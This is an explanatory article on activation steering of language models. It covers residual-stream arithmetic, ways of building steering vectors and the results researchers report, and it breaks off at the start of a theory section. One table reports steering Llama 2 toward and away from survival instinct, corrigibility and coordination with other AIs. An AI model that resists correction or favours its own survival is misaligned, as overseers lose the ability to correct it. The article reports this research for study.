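# Steering language models by changing their residual-stream activations

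## The residual stream and what it means to steer it

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by adding a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the numbers the network computes at a chosen point as it runs. The rest of the computation uses the altered values. The user's text and the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, stay the same. Researchers have used the method to make models more or less flattering, more or less ready to refuse a request, or more likely to bring up weddings.

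### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. Llama 2 7B, a small open model common in steering experiments, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. GPT-2-XL, an older model, has activations of 1,600 numbers. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran many of the early steering experiments on it in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*.

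A forward pass is one run through the model, from the input tokens to the last layer. At the end, the model converts the last token's activation into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. The software uses these probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

What matters for steering is how the layers pass on their results. A layer does not replace the activation it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

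hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + fₖ(hₖ)

Here hₖ is the activation entering layer k, and fₖ is everything that layer computes. Each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, and the running total is the residual stream. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the representation passed between the layers of a transformer, the standard design for language models. Inside each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then works on each token separately.

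Suppose now that an engineer adds a vector d to the stream at some layer. Every later layer only adds to the total, so d is still in the sum at the top, unless some later layer happens to write the opposite of it. Each later layer also receives a changed input and therefore computes a changed update. Written out, the difference at the top of the stack between the steered and unsteered activations is

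d + Σ [fₖ(h′ₖ) − fₖ(hₖ)]

where the sum runs over the layers above the point of intervention and the prime marks the steered run. The first term is the vector itself, carried along unchanged. The second collects the reactions of the later layers, and it can strengthen the first term, cancel part of it or do something unrelated. It also depends on the input, which is one reason why the same vector can have different effects on different prompts.

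A vector added at one token can also alter the processing of later tokens, because attention at those tokens draws on the activations of earlier ones. If steering changes which token the model produces, the new token enters the next pass at the bottom layer, like any other input token.

### Adding and subtracting a vector

In the notation of Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, the operation is

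h′ = h + αv

where h is the activation, v the steering vector and α the strength. A common choice of v is the average activation on examples that show a behaviour minus the average on examples that do not. A positive α then moves the activation towards the examples with the behaviour, and a negative α moves it the opposite way. Anyone who wants less flattery can therefore take a flattery vector and subtract it.

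However, subtracting the flattery direction differs from removing it. If an activation has no component along that direction, a negative α gives it a negative component, which may correspond to bluntness, to something else, or to nothing the model encountered in training.

For example, the three-number activation h = (1, 2, 2) has length ‖h‖ = √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, and the vector v = (2, 1, −2) also has length 3. Adding v to h with α = 1 gives the new activation h′ = (3, 3, 0), whose length is √18, or about 4.24. The cosine of the angle between h and h′ is h·h′ / (‖h‖‖h′‖) = 9 / (3 × 4.24) ≈ 0.707, so the angle is 45 degrees. The table also shows the results of adding v at half strength, subtracting v, and adding two vectors that point the same way as v, one a tenth as long and the other ten times as long.

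| Vector | α | New activation | New length | Relative size of push, \|α\|‖v‖/‖h‖ | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, −2) | 0.5 | (2, 2.5, 1) | 3.35 | 0.5 | 27° |
| (2, 1, −2) | 1 | (3, 3, 0) | 4.24 | 1 | 45° |
| (2, 1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 1, 4) | 4.24 | 1 | 45°, the other way |
| (0.2, 0.1, −0.2) | 1 | (1.2, 2.1, 1.8) | 3.01 | 0.1 | 6° |
| (20, 10, −20) | 1 | (21, 12, −18) | 30.1 | 10 | 84° |

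Three rows have α = 1, but the activation barely moves in one of them and loses almost all of its original direction in another. The difference comes from the ratio in the fifth column, which is the length of the added vector αv divided by the length of the original activation h. Lengthening h has the same effect as shortening v. For an activation of (10, 20, 20), the middle-sized vector at α = 1 would give a ratio of only 0.1.

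The example is simple because v is perpendicular to h. In general, ‖h′‖² = ‖h‖² + 2α(h·v) + α²‖v‖², so when v points partly along h, adding it gives a longer activation than subtracting it.

Before a layer processes the stream, it rescales its copy to a standard size, a step called layer normalisation. If the result in the last row, (21, 12, −18), is scaled back to length 3, the original activation contributes only (0.1, 0.2, 0.2), a tenth of its previous size. Steering vectors this large relative to the stream are used in practice. In GPT-2-XL, Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger" and added the difference at a strength of 10, which made the added vector nearly ten times as long as the stream. They estimated that about 90% of the normalised stream then came from the vector. They added it only at the opening tokens of the prompt, and the completions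 were angry but still readable.

### Why the strength alone is not enough

Published values of α are hard to compare for the same reason. At α = 1, the anger vector in GPT-2-XL was nearly as long as the residual-stream vector it was added to. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), on fear-related steering in a model that takes both images and text, reports stream lengths of about 244 to 391 at three layers and steering directions of length 33 to 59, so adding the raw difference once shifts the stream by roughly one seventh of its length.

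Turner and colleagues found that the residual-stream vector is much shorter in the early layers of GPT-2-XL than at layer 20. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that its length also grows with model size, and notes that researchers nonetheless conventionally report α in raw units. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that one fixed α would therefore be a negligible edit at one place and an overwhelming one at another.

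The usual remedy is to build the ratio into the formula. Lu and colleagues, who use a steered copy of a reasoning model to train an unsteered one, scale v to length 1 and then multiply it by the length of the current activation:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v

α is now the length of the push relative to each token's activation at every layer. The values selected for five models range from 0.05 to 0.30. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) instead uses the same push for every token and reports its length divided by the average activation length at that layer. The two conventions differ slightly, because a fixed push is relatively larger for tokens with shorter activations.

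*FearCaut-Qwen* argues against using the full stream length as the unit, because α = 1 would be about seven times larger than any contrast in the data and would wreck the text. That is a good reason not to start at 1, but hardly an objection to the unit, since an α of about 0.14 steers as strongly as the raw difference.

There is no general answer to how large a push is safe. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a paper on switching a model's output from English to Chinese, reports that many effective settings changed the activation only modestly and that larger changes more often came with unstable or degenerate text. The ratio measures the size of the push but doesn't predict its effect by itself. Raj compared steering vectors with random vectors of the same length, at the same layers and strengths. On a scale from 0 to 1, the steering vectors moved the target behaviour by 0.124 on average,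 and the random ones by about 0.001.

### Other ways to change a model's behaviour

Prompting adds an instruction or examples to the input, and the network then runs as usual. Turner and colleagues point out that a prompt either contains a given word or does not, whereas the steering strength α can vary continuously.

Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter takes fewer resources because the original weights stay frozen and training fits only two thin matrices, whose product is added to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-64 adapter has about 3% as many numbers to train.

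A task vector is a fine-tuned model's weights minus the original model's weights. Like a steering vector, it can be scaled, added or subtracted, but it changes weights rather than activations. Model merging combines the weights, or whole layers, of several models into one.

If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, a weight-based method that changes W to W + ΔW changes the output by ΔWx, which varies with the input, whereas plain steering adds the same αv whatever the input is. The two are closely related for small changes, and *First-Order Steering* (2026) uses this connection to turn weight updates into steering vectors. Its derivation also shows that, to a first approximation, any smooth merging rule amounts to adding the task vectors together if, near zero strength, it responds to each model's update in proportion to that update.

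### The scales on which researchers report effects

The effect size of a steering vector is how much it changes some measure of the target behaviour from its unsteered value. These measures vary a good deal.

The simplest is the probability of the matching answer in a multiple-choice question. Raj used questions with one answer that fits the behaviour and one that opposes it. If the model gives these answers the logits z⁺ and z⁻, the score is

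p = e^(z⁺) / (e^(z⁺) + e^(z⁻))

If z⁺ is 1 and z⁻ is 2, the probability is 0.27. If steering brings both logits to 1.5, the probability rises to 0.50, an effect of +0.23. The researcher then averages the effect over all the questions. Some papers instead report the change in z⁺ − z⁻, which has no upper limit. The choice of measure matters when the probability is near 0 or 1. Raising z⁺ − z⁻ by 1 lifts a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but lifts a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98.

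This score is exact and takes little compute, but it reflects only the two answers. If steering made the model put nearly all its probability on gibberish, p could stay the same. Raj encountered a similar failure when moving to free text, and had to discard 12 of 288 sets of answers because at least one answer in each didn't finish within the 4,096-token limit.

To score free text, researchers usually use a judge, a second language model that grades each answer against a written description of the behaviour. On a scale of 0 to 2, the grades typically mean absent, partial and clear. A scale of 0 to 100 allows finer grades, but a judge may not use it evenly, so the difference between 40 and 50 may not equal the difference between 80 and 90. Judges also grade differently from one another and from people. Raj, whose judge graded from 0 to 4, did not check its grades against human ones.

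The third measure is the share of outputs that show the behaviour. In one experiment by Turner and colleagues, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions mentioned weddings when they added the vector at the best layer, compared with about 2% without steering. The share depends on the rule for what counts, and here a completion counted if it contained any of nine words, such as "bride" or "honeymoon". For a range of other topics, they asked GPT-3.5 whether each text was about the topic, and steering mostly raised the share by 5 to 20 percentage points. The single-word test is plainly easier to pass, but it doesn't explain the whole gap, because the vectors and strengths also differed.

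The rule for summarizing scores can greatly affect the result. For example, if ten answers all move from 1 to 2 on a judge's scale of 0 to 4, the average rises by one point, the share scoring at least 2 rises from 0% to 100%, and the share scoring at least 3 stays at 0%.

Dividing each result by the length of its scale does not solve the problem. In Raj's free-text test, steering towards sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) raised the judge's average from 2.29 to 2.77. That is 0.48 points, or 0.12 of the scale, which looks like a neat match for the average gain of 0.124 on multiple-choice questions. The match is a coincidence. The first figure covers one behaviour in one direction, and the second averages over seven behaviours in both. With the other two behaviours in the free-text test the resemblance disappears:

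| Behaviour, judge's average (0 to 4) | Steered against it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Raj chose the vectors, layers and strengths by their effect on multiple-choice questions, then kept the same settings for free text. There, steering towards refusal slightly reduced it, and hallucination (making things up) rose whether Raj steered towards or away from it. Good multiple-choice scores are weak evidence that steering will work on free text, because choosing between two answers is a different task from writing several paragraphs.

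The reported size of a steering effect depends on the baseline as well as the scale. An effect can be measured as the difference from the unsteered model, or as the difference between a run at +α and a run at −α. Raj compared +α with −α in a first search for promising layers, then compared with the unsteered model for the final results. In the sycophancy row above, the same vectors have an effect of 0.48 points when compared with the unsteered model and 1.42 points when +α is compared with −α.

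## How steering vectors are computed and applied

A steering method needs a direction in activation space and a rule for using it. The direction may come from comparing the model's activations on contrasting texts, from training, or from a dictionary of features that another network has learned. Engineers usually add the direction at a fixed strength, but they can also remove it, rotate activations towards it, or apply it only at some tokens.

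### Vectors from contrasting texts

Activation Addition, the 2023 method behind the wedding and anger vectors, needs only two short prompts. Turner and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Write one prompt with the property and one without it, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations entering a chosen layer.
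3. Subtract the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", position by position.
4. Multiply the differences by the strength and add them to the activations of the user's prompt at the same layer, starting from its first token. The rest of the forward pass runs as usual.

Strictly speaking, this gives a short series of vectors, one for each position in the padded prompts. It takes two forward passes and no training, but it relies on the strong assumption that the two prompts differ in sentiment and in little else that affects the model. "Love" and "Hate" also differ in how common they are and in which words tend to follow them, and a single pair of prompts can't average those differences out.

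Besides the wedding experiments, Turner and colleagues tested the method on toxicity and sentiment. On prompts from a standard toxicity test, steering lowered the average toxicity score (0 to 1) of OPT, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, from 0.134 to 0.112, but that of the newer Llama 3 8B only from 0.114 to 0.108. Llama 3's continuations of negative film reviews were positive 67% of the time with steering and 42% without. However, steering raised their perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to another model, from 6.1 to 15.2. Adding the wedding vector hardly changed GPT-2-XL's accuracy on a test of factual completions. Turner and colleagues tried prompt pairs until they found ones that worked, and they also published some that failed, so their demonstrations are better evidence of what the method can do than of how often it works.

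Contrastive Activation Addition replaces the single pair with hundreds. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour and the other shows its opposite. They ran the model on each question twice, once with the letter of the matching answer at the end and once with the other letter, and recorded the activation a at that letter. The steering vector is the average difference over N questions:

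v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, matching letter) − a(question, opposing letter)]

The two texts in a pair differ by a single token, the answer letter, so subtracting their activations largely cancels the wording of the question. But activations for "A" always differ from activations for "B", whatever the behaviour, and this difference averages out only if the answer that matches the behaviour is "A" about as often as "B".

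Panickssery and colleagues scaled the vectors for seven behaviours to a common length and added them at every token after the user's prompt. The table gives their results at strengths of −1, 0 and +1. Corrigibility here means letting people correct or modify the model, and myopic reward means preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later.

| Behaviour | Multiple choice: −1 | 0 | +1 | Free text: −1 | 0 | +1 |
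|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Myopic reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
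| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

The multiple-choice columns show the average probability of the matching answer in Llama 2 13B. The free-text columns show GPT-4's grades for Llama 2 7B. The scale was nominally 1 to 10, but some averages are below 1, so GPT-4 also gave zeros. On multiple choice, adding the vector raised the probability by 0.17 on average, and subtracting it lowered the probability by 0.10. Sycophancy fell on multiple choice whether the vector was added or subtracted, but moved as intended in free text. Refusal moved as intended on multiple choice but did not change in free text. Part of the mismatch may come from using two different models. Panickssery and colleagues also chose the best layers using the same 50 questions they tested on, which can make the results look slightly better than they are.

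Steering had little effect on general knowledge. On a broad multiple-choice test, the 13B model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. Computing a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU.

### A difference in means by hand

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers. Two positive film reviews give (4, 7) and (6, 5), and two negative ones give (3, 1) and (1, 3). The positive mean is (5, 6) and the negative mean is (2, 2), so the difference in means is

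v = (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4)

which has length 5 and unit direction u = (0.6, 0.8). Pairing the reviews makes no difference to the result. In the order given, the paired differences are (1, 6) and (5, 2), and their average is again (3, 4). These two differences point almost 60 degrees apart, so v is a compromise that matches neither of them.

The dot product of an activation with u gives its position along the sentiment direction. The positive reviews lie at 8.0 and 7.6, and the negative ones at 2.6 and 3.0. A new activation of (2, 1) lies at 2.0. Adding v at α = 0.5 moves it to (3.5, 3), which lies at 4.5.

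Instead of averaging the differences, one can take their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. But the standard calculation begins by subtracting the mean, so if every difference is positive minus negative, it removes the difference in means itself. In the example, this leaves (−2, 2) and (2, −2), whose principal component is (0.71, −0.71), almost at right angles to v. Reversing the second subtraction solves the problem. The differences are then (1, 6) and (−5, −2), subtracting their mean leaves (3, 4) and (−3, −4), and the principal component is u.

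*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, pairs activations at random so that their differences have mixed signs, and scales each difference to length 1. It also tests a simpler version that uses only the positive examples. For the two positive reviews, this version again gives (0.71, −0.71), the direction in which positive reviews differ from each other. Both versions assume that the concept is the main source of variation in the data, which may not be true. A principal component also has no sign, because u and −u fit equally well, so someone has to use labelled examples to determine which direction is positive.

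Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) note in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* that difference in means coincides with Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical optimum for separating two groups, under the assumption that the activations within each group spread equally in all directions. The method also misses any contrast that leaves the means unchanged. If one group has the values −1 and 1 along some direction and the other has −3 and 3, both means are 0, so the difference between them is also 0.

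HiDRA multiplies each activation by a large random matrix, then shrinks the negative entries of the result and leaves the positive ones unchanged. If the shrinking factor is 0.1, the averages of the two groups become 0.45 and 1.35, so a difference in means can pick up the contrast. HiDRA adds the steering vector in this larger space and maps the result back to the original one. It needs no training and no more data than an ordinary difference in means. The proof that it captures more of the contrast assumes the features in an activation are independent and normally distributed, which is a considerable simplification.

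### Letting a model write the contrast

Answer letters are an odd place to look for a trait that people care about in conversation. Persona Vectors, a pipeline that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes activations from full answers instead. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, follow it in these steps:

1. A person writes a definition of the trait.
2. A language model turns the definition into pairs of opposing prompts, one calling for the trait and one for its opposite, and also writes a set of questions.
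3. The model under study answers every question under both prompts of every pair.
4. For each answer, the researchers average the activations over the answer's tokens. They subtract the average for the opposing prompt and then average the differences over all pairs and questions.

Robertson and colleagues used five prompt pairs and 100 questions, which gave 500 differences at each layer. They also recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, but found that vectors averaged over the answer steered better.

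A judge model can filter the answers before they are averaged. A model doesn't always do what a prompt asks, and including answers without the trait would weaken the contrast. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) uses two judges from the Persona Vectors pipeline, one to grade whether an answer shows the trait and the other whether it is coherent.

The pipeline needs hardly any human labour, but it needs capable models to write the prompts and grade the answers. *PERSONA* (2026), which uses a similar pipeline, tried several models as prompt writers and found that even compact open ones produced effective vectors. The pipeline also assumes that the steered model can already show the trait when prompted, because the vector captures only what the prompts change. This includes unintended changes, so if the prompts for flattery also make the answers longer, the vector will partly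 encode length.

Plain difference in means is still used for behaviours that occur without a prompt designed to elicit them. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) takes 100 items, labels those on which the model's response derailed, and uses half the items to compute a vector at layer 40. It scales the vector to length 1 and adds it at every token while the model responds to the other half. It also runs the model at α = 0, because the steering software itself might change the output slightly.

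### Vectors from training

None of the recipes above checks, while building a vector, what the vector does to the model's text. Training builds that check in. The simplest version, which Wu, Arora and colleagues call a supervised steering vector, adds a vector w at every token and adjusts it to make sample responses containing the concept more probable:

maximise Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; h + w)

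Here x is the instruction, yₜ is the t-th token of the sample response, and h + w means that the model runs with w added. Training changes only the entries of w. The method needs sample responses but no negative examples. It also needs backward passes, which take more memory than ordinary use of the model. It assumes that a vector that makes the samples likely represents the concept, but a vector that imitates their style would also score well.

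ReFT-r1, which Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced in the same paper, trains one vector both to detect the concept and to steer towards it. For each token it computes a detection score, aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ·w). It averages the k highest scores and adds w to every token at that strength. If four tokens score 4, 3, 1 and 0 and k is 2, the strength is 3.5. Training then solves

minimise −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; steered) + λ Σ aᵢ

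where the second sum covers the tokens outside the top k, which here add 1 + 0. The penalty, with weight λ, favours a vector that responds strongly to a few tokens and hardly at all to the rest. Once trained, the vector works like any other, and the user picks α.

Wu, Arora and colleagues used 144 examples for each concept, half with the concept and half without. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses with the concept, while the model to be steered wrote the ones without it, in response to different instructions. Any method that contrasts the two halves therefore picks up differences in author and subject as well as the concept. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) avoided this by having one model answer each instruction twice, once with the concept and once without.

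Paired responses also make it possible to train on preferences. Reference-free Preference Steering, or RePS, rewards the vector for making the response with the concept more probable than the ordinary one when the vector is added, and less probable when its direction is removed. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, define two margins. Let S(y) be the average log-probability per token of the ordinary response and S(yᶜ) that of the response with the concept. Then

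Δ⁺ = β⁺ S(yᶜ) − S(y), with the vector added

Δ⁻ = β⁻ S(y) − S(yᶜ), with its direction removed

and training minimises −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weight β⁺ is the amount by which the unsteered model's total log-probability for the ordinary response exceeds that for the other response, or 1 if that is larger. If the totals are −40 and −65, β⁺ is 25, so training concentrates on the response that the model finds unlikely. β⁻ is the same quantity with the roles reversed, which here makes it 1.

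BiPO, an earlier preference method, scores each response relative to its probability in the unsteered model. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that this limits how well the vector steers, because steering is meant to produce responses that are improbable under the original model, such as a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. RePS omits this comparison and trains on 72 response pairs per concept. It draws a new positive strength α at random for each training step, so the vector doesn't depend on a single value.

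### A strength that varies by token

All the vectors so far are applied with equal strength at every steered token. Heyman and Vandeputte tested whether a prompt also changes the activations equally at every token. They generated a response under a steering prompt, ran the model on the same response without that prompt, and computed the difference between the two runs' activations at each token. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model prompted to be sycophantic, the difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others.

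Their Prompt Steering Replacement, PSR, imitates this pattern with a gate:

h′ = h + α · max(0, h·w + b) · z

PSR shifts each activation along a direction z, and a gate with trained weights w and b computes the size of the shift from that activation. The method assumes that a prompt's effect at a given layer lies along one direction, and that the strength of this effect at a token can be predicted from the token's unsteered activation. One version of PSR steers a single layer, and another steers all layers.

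Training data consist of prompts with and without the steering instruction, plus the responses to the steered prompts, optionally filtered to remove failures. Heyman and Vandeputte tried two objectives. One minimises the squared difference between the activations under PSR and under the prompt, and the other maximises the probability of the response, as in ordinary language-model training. A further penalty applies if the gate's outputs for a response sum to less than 1, because a gate stuck at zero would never learn. For traits that fit the assumptions badly, the probability objective could work better, so matching the prompt's activations closely is useful for some traits but isn't necessary for good steering.

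### Networks that write the vector

A hypernetwork is a network whose output is used as parameters for another network. In steering, it can turn a description such as "use C++ syntax" into a steering vector, with no new data or training for that concept. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) built one from a copy of the steered model with its later layers removed. They trained the copy to produce vectors that make the desired responses more probable, while keeping the steered model frozen.

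Three versions of the hypernetwork were compared on Gemma 2 2B, using descriptions not seen in training. Scores range from 0 to 2 and combine the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The version that received only the description scored 0.37. One that also received the user's prompt scored 0.48, and one that had access to the steered model's activations on that prompt scored 0.61. This last version scored higher, at 0.74, on descriptions from its training set.

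The network needs a lot of training before it can save work on each new concept. Sun and colleagues trained on about 16,000 descriptions, with 72 prompts for each, and found that performance rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of descriptions doubled. The method assumes that a new concept is similar enough to the training concepts for the network to interpolate.

*VISTA* (2026) starts from a few survey answers instead of a description. It infers the user's values from them and uses a small hypernetwork to turn those values into an intervention in Llama 3 8B. *HyperTransport* (2026) applies the idea to image generators.

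Yang and colleagues measured how much labelled data the methods need by cutting the training set from 144 examples per concept to as few as 6. Difference in means and HyperSteer kept a relatively large share of their full effect with a few examples, while ReFT-r1 and the all-layer version of PSR needed more. HyperSteer has an advantage because it trains one network on all the concepts together, so the network still gets many examples in total when each concept has only a few.

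### Directions from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Its encoder computes how strongly each dictionary entry, or feature, is present:

fⱼ = g(h·eⱼ + bⱼ)

where eⱼ is the feature's encoder direction, bⱼ an offset, and g a function that sets weak values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation approximately as the sum of fⱼdⱼ over all features. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many features at once. Afterwards, a language model looks at the texts on which each feature is active and writes a label for it, such as "references to weddings".

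To steer, an engineer finds a feature with a suitable label and adds its decoder direction dⱼ, scaled by α, to the residual stream. The engineer can instead clamp the feature's activation fⱼ to a chosen value, in which case the size of the change depends on how active the feature already is.

Unlike other methods, this one doesn't require labelled examples, but training the dictionary takes a vast number of activations. Most researchers therefore use published dictionaries, which exist only for certain models and layers. The approach assumes that the desired concept is one of the dictionary's features, that this feature is labelled correctly, and that a direction which helps reconstruct activations will also change behaviour when added.

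The last assumption is the weakest. Wu, Arora and colleagues used labelled data, rather than the features' own labels, to find the feature that best detected each concept. These features were much better detectors but slightly worse steering vectors.

### Removing or setting a component

An engineer who wants to take a concept out of an activation, and not just push against it, can subtract the component along v:

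h′ = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

In the film-review example, the activation (2, 1) has a component of 2.0 along the unit direction u = (0.6, 0.8). Removing it gives (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with u is 0. There is no strength setting to tune, because the activation determines the size of the edit. Removal needs no data beyond what was used to compute the vector. Later layers can add a component along u again, so removing it at one layer doesn't guarantee that the concept stays out.

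A component of zero may not be neutral either. The negative reviews in the example averaged 2.8 along u and the positive ones 7.8, so the midpoint is 5.3. An activation at 0 is therefore further towards the negative side than either of the negative reviews. Removing the component makes sense when zero corresponds to the absence of the concept, as it might for a topic that most texts never mention, but it makes less sense for a scale with two ends, such as sentiment. The version in RePS removes the component only when it is positive, so it at least leaves negative components unchanged.

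Instead of zero, one can choose any target c for the component:

h′ = h + (c − h·u) u

*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) sets c to the average component on prompts that contain a given instruction. It computes u from last-token activations on pairs of prompts with and without the instruction, such as a request for JSON output. If an activation's component is below c, steering adds the difference, and if it already equals c, the activation doesn't change. With c = 7.8, steering adds 5.8 along u to the film-review activation.

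When the prompt left out the formatting instructions, models steered with this rule followed them about 30% of the time, compared with about 10% without steering. Stolfo and colleagues left the model unsteered if steering did not improve results on separate validation prompts at any layer. Heyman and Vandeputte point out that evening out the component across tokens differs greatly from what a prompt does, though it may prevent oversteering.

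### Rotating and transporting activations

Rotation turns an activation without changing its length. If θ is the angle between h and the target direction u, and t is the fraction of that angle to cover, then

h′ = ‖h‖ · [sin((1 − t)θ) · h/‖h‖ + sin(tθ) · u] / sin θ

The rotation leaves the activation h unchanged at t = 0 and points it along u at its original length at t = 1. Yang and colleagues list Spherical Steering among the methods of this kind, and *Angular Steering* (2025) also controls behaviour by rotation. Since u can be a difference in means, rotation can require as little data as computing that difference. The assumption is that the activation's direction carries the concept and that its length should not change. However, a full rotation is drastic because it removes everything in h perpendicular to u.

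Transport maps start from whole groups of activations. The aim is to move activations from a source set, such as toxic sentences, so that as a group they resemble those from a target set, such as polite ones. LinEAS, which Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, describe and build on, gives every entry of the activation its own multiplier ω and offset β:

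h′ⱼ = ωⱼhⱼ + βⱼ

Training reduces the Wasserstein distance between the two groups. For one entry and groups of equal size, computing this distance amounts to sorting both sets of values and measuring the gaps between values of the same rank. Training fits the maps for all layers together and needs a source set and a target set, but their examples don't have to be paired.

In the film-review example, the negative reviews have first entries of 1 and 3, and the positive ones have 4 and 6, so adding 3 to the negative entries gives the positive ones. Adding 4 does the same for the second entry, so the transport map adds the difference in means, (3, 4). If the positive reviews had first entries of 3 and 7, the map would have to multiply by 2 and add 1, which adding a constant vector cannot do. Because LinEAS treats each entry separately, it can still miss differences in how the entries vary together.

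A user can apply the map partially by taking (1 − λ)h + λh′, with λ between 0 and 1. Unlike α, λ has a natural maximum. At λ = 1 the map is applied in full, and the source activations should look like target activations. The table shows the result of applying each rule to the activation (2, 1).

| Rule | New activation | Length | Component along u |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.0 |
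| Add v at α = 0.5 | (3.5, 3) | 4.61 | 4.5 |
| Remove the component along v | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Set the component to the positive average | (5.48, 5.64) | 7.86 | 7.8 |
| Rotate halfway towards u | (1.72, 1.43) | 2.24 | 2.2 |
| Transport at λ = 1 | (5, 5) | 7.07 | 7.0 |

Rotation barely changes this activation's component along u, because the activation is short and already points within 27 degrees of u. Even rotating it all the way to u would raise the component only to 2.24, well short of the negative reviews' average. This steering is weak if the later layers respond to the component's absolute size, but it may not be if they respond to the component's share of the activation.

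Some methods recompute the direction as they move the activation. Yang and colleagues describe ODESteer as following the slope of a learned function in several small steps, while FLAS trains a network to compute the direction from a text description and the current activation. These methods can follow a curved path where a single vector would overshoot, but they require more training and more computation per token.

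### Steering only when a condition holds

A vector that reduces toxicity also acts on harmless text, where it can't help and may do harm. Conditional methods therefore use the activation to decide whether or how strongly to steer. As Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues summarise it, CAST steers only if the cosine similarity between the activation and a stored direction exceeds a threshold. MERA varies the steering strength in proportion to the activation's distance from a classifier's boundary.

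Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering, or DSAS, separates the test from the steering rule, so it works with vectors and transport maps alike. If T(h) is the steered activation, the method uses

h′ = (1 − p(h)) · h + p(h) · T(h)

where p(h) is a number between 0 and 1 that a simple classifier computes for each token and layer. With p = 0.9 the token gets nearly the full push, and with p = 0.05 it stays almost unchanged. The extra cost is about two arithmetic operations per entry of the activation, which is tiny next to the work of a layer.

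DSAS needs three sets of texts. The source set shows the unwanted behaviour, the target set shows the wanted behaviour, and the control set contains text that steering should not affect. The source and target sets determine T, and the classifier learns to distinguish source texts from control texts. The target set can also serve as the control set if it is broad, such as ordinary polite text. If it covers only a narrow kind of response, the control set has to be broader, or the model may start giving that response everywhere.

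The classifier is trained on activations averaged over whole texts, because individual tokens aren't labelled for toxicity, but it is applied to single tokens. It is also trained on unsteered activations, although in use, steering at earlier layers may already have changed its inputs. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that this second mismatch is mostly harmless, because an activation that has already moved away from the source set gets a lower p and is steered less. A third weakness, which is harder to avoid, is that the classifier outputs values near 0.5 for every activation at a layer where the two sets aren't separated. DSAS then becomes ordinary steering at half strength at that layer, unless the engineer skips it.

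## Theory: why adding a vector can change behaviour, and when it should fail

Most explanations of steering start from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a language model represents each high-level concept, such as the language of a text, as a direction in activation space. This is taken to mean both that the dot product of an activation with a suitable direction measures how far the concept is present, and that adding a suitable direction to the activation changes the concept in the output. Steering relies on the second claim, which the first does not guarantee.

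### Reading a concept and causing it

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made both claims precise for the last step of a model, which turns the final activation λ into logits. Each word y has a vector γ(y), and its logit is λ·γ(y). The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

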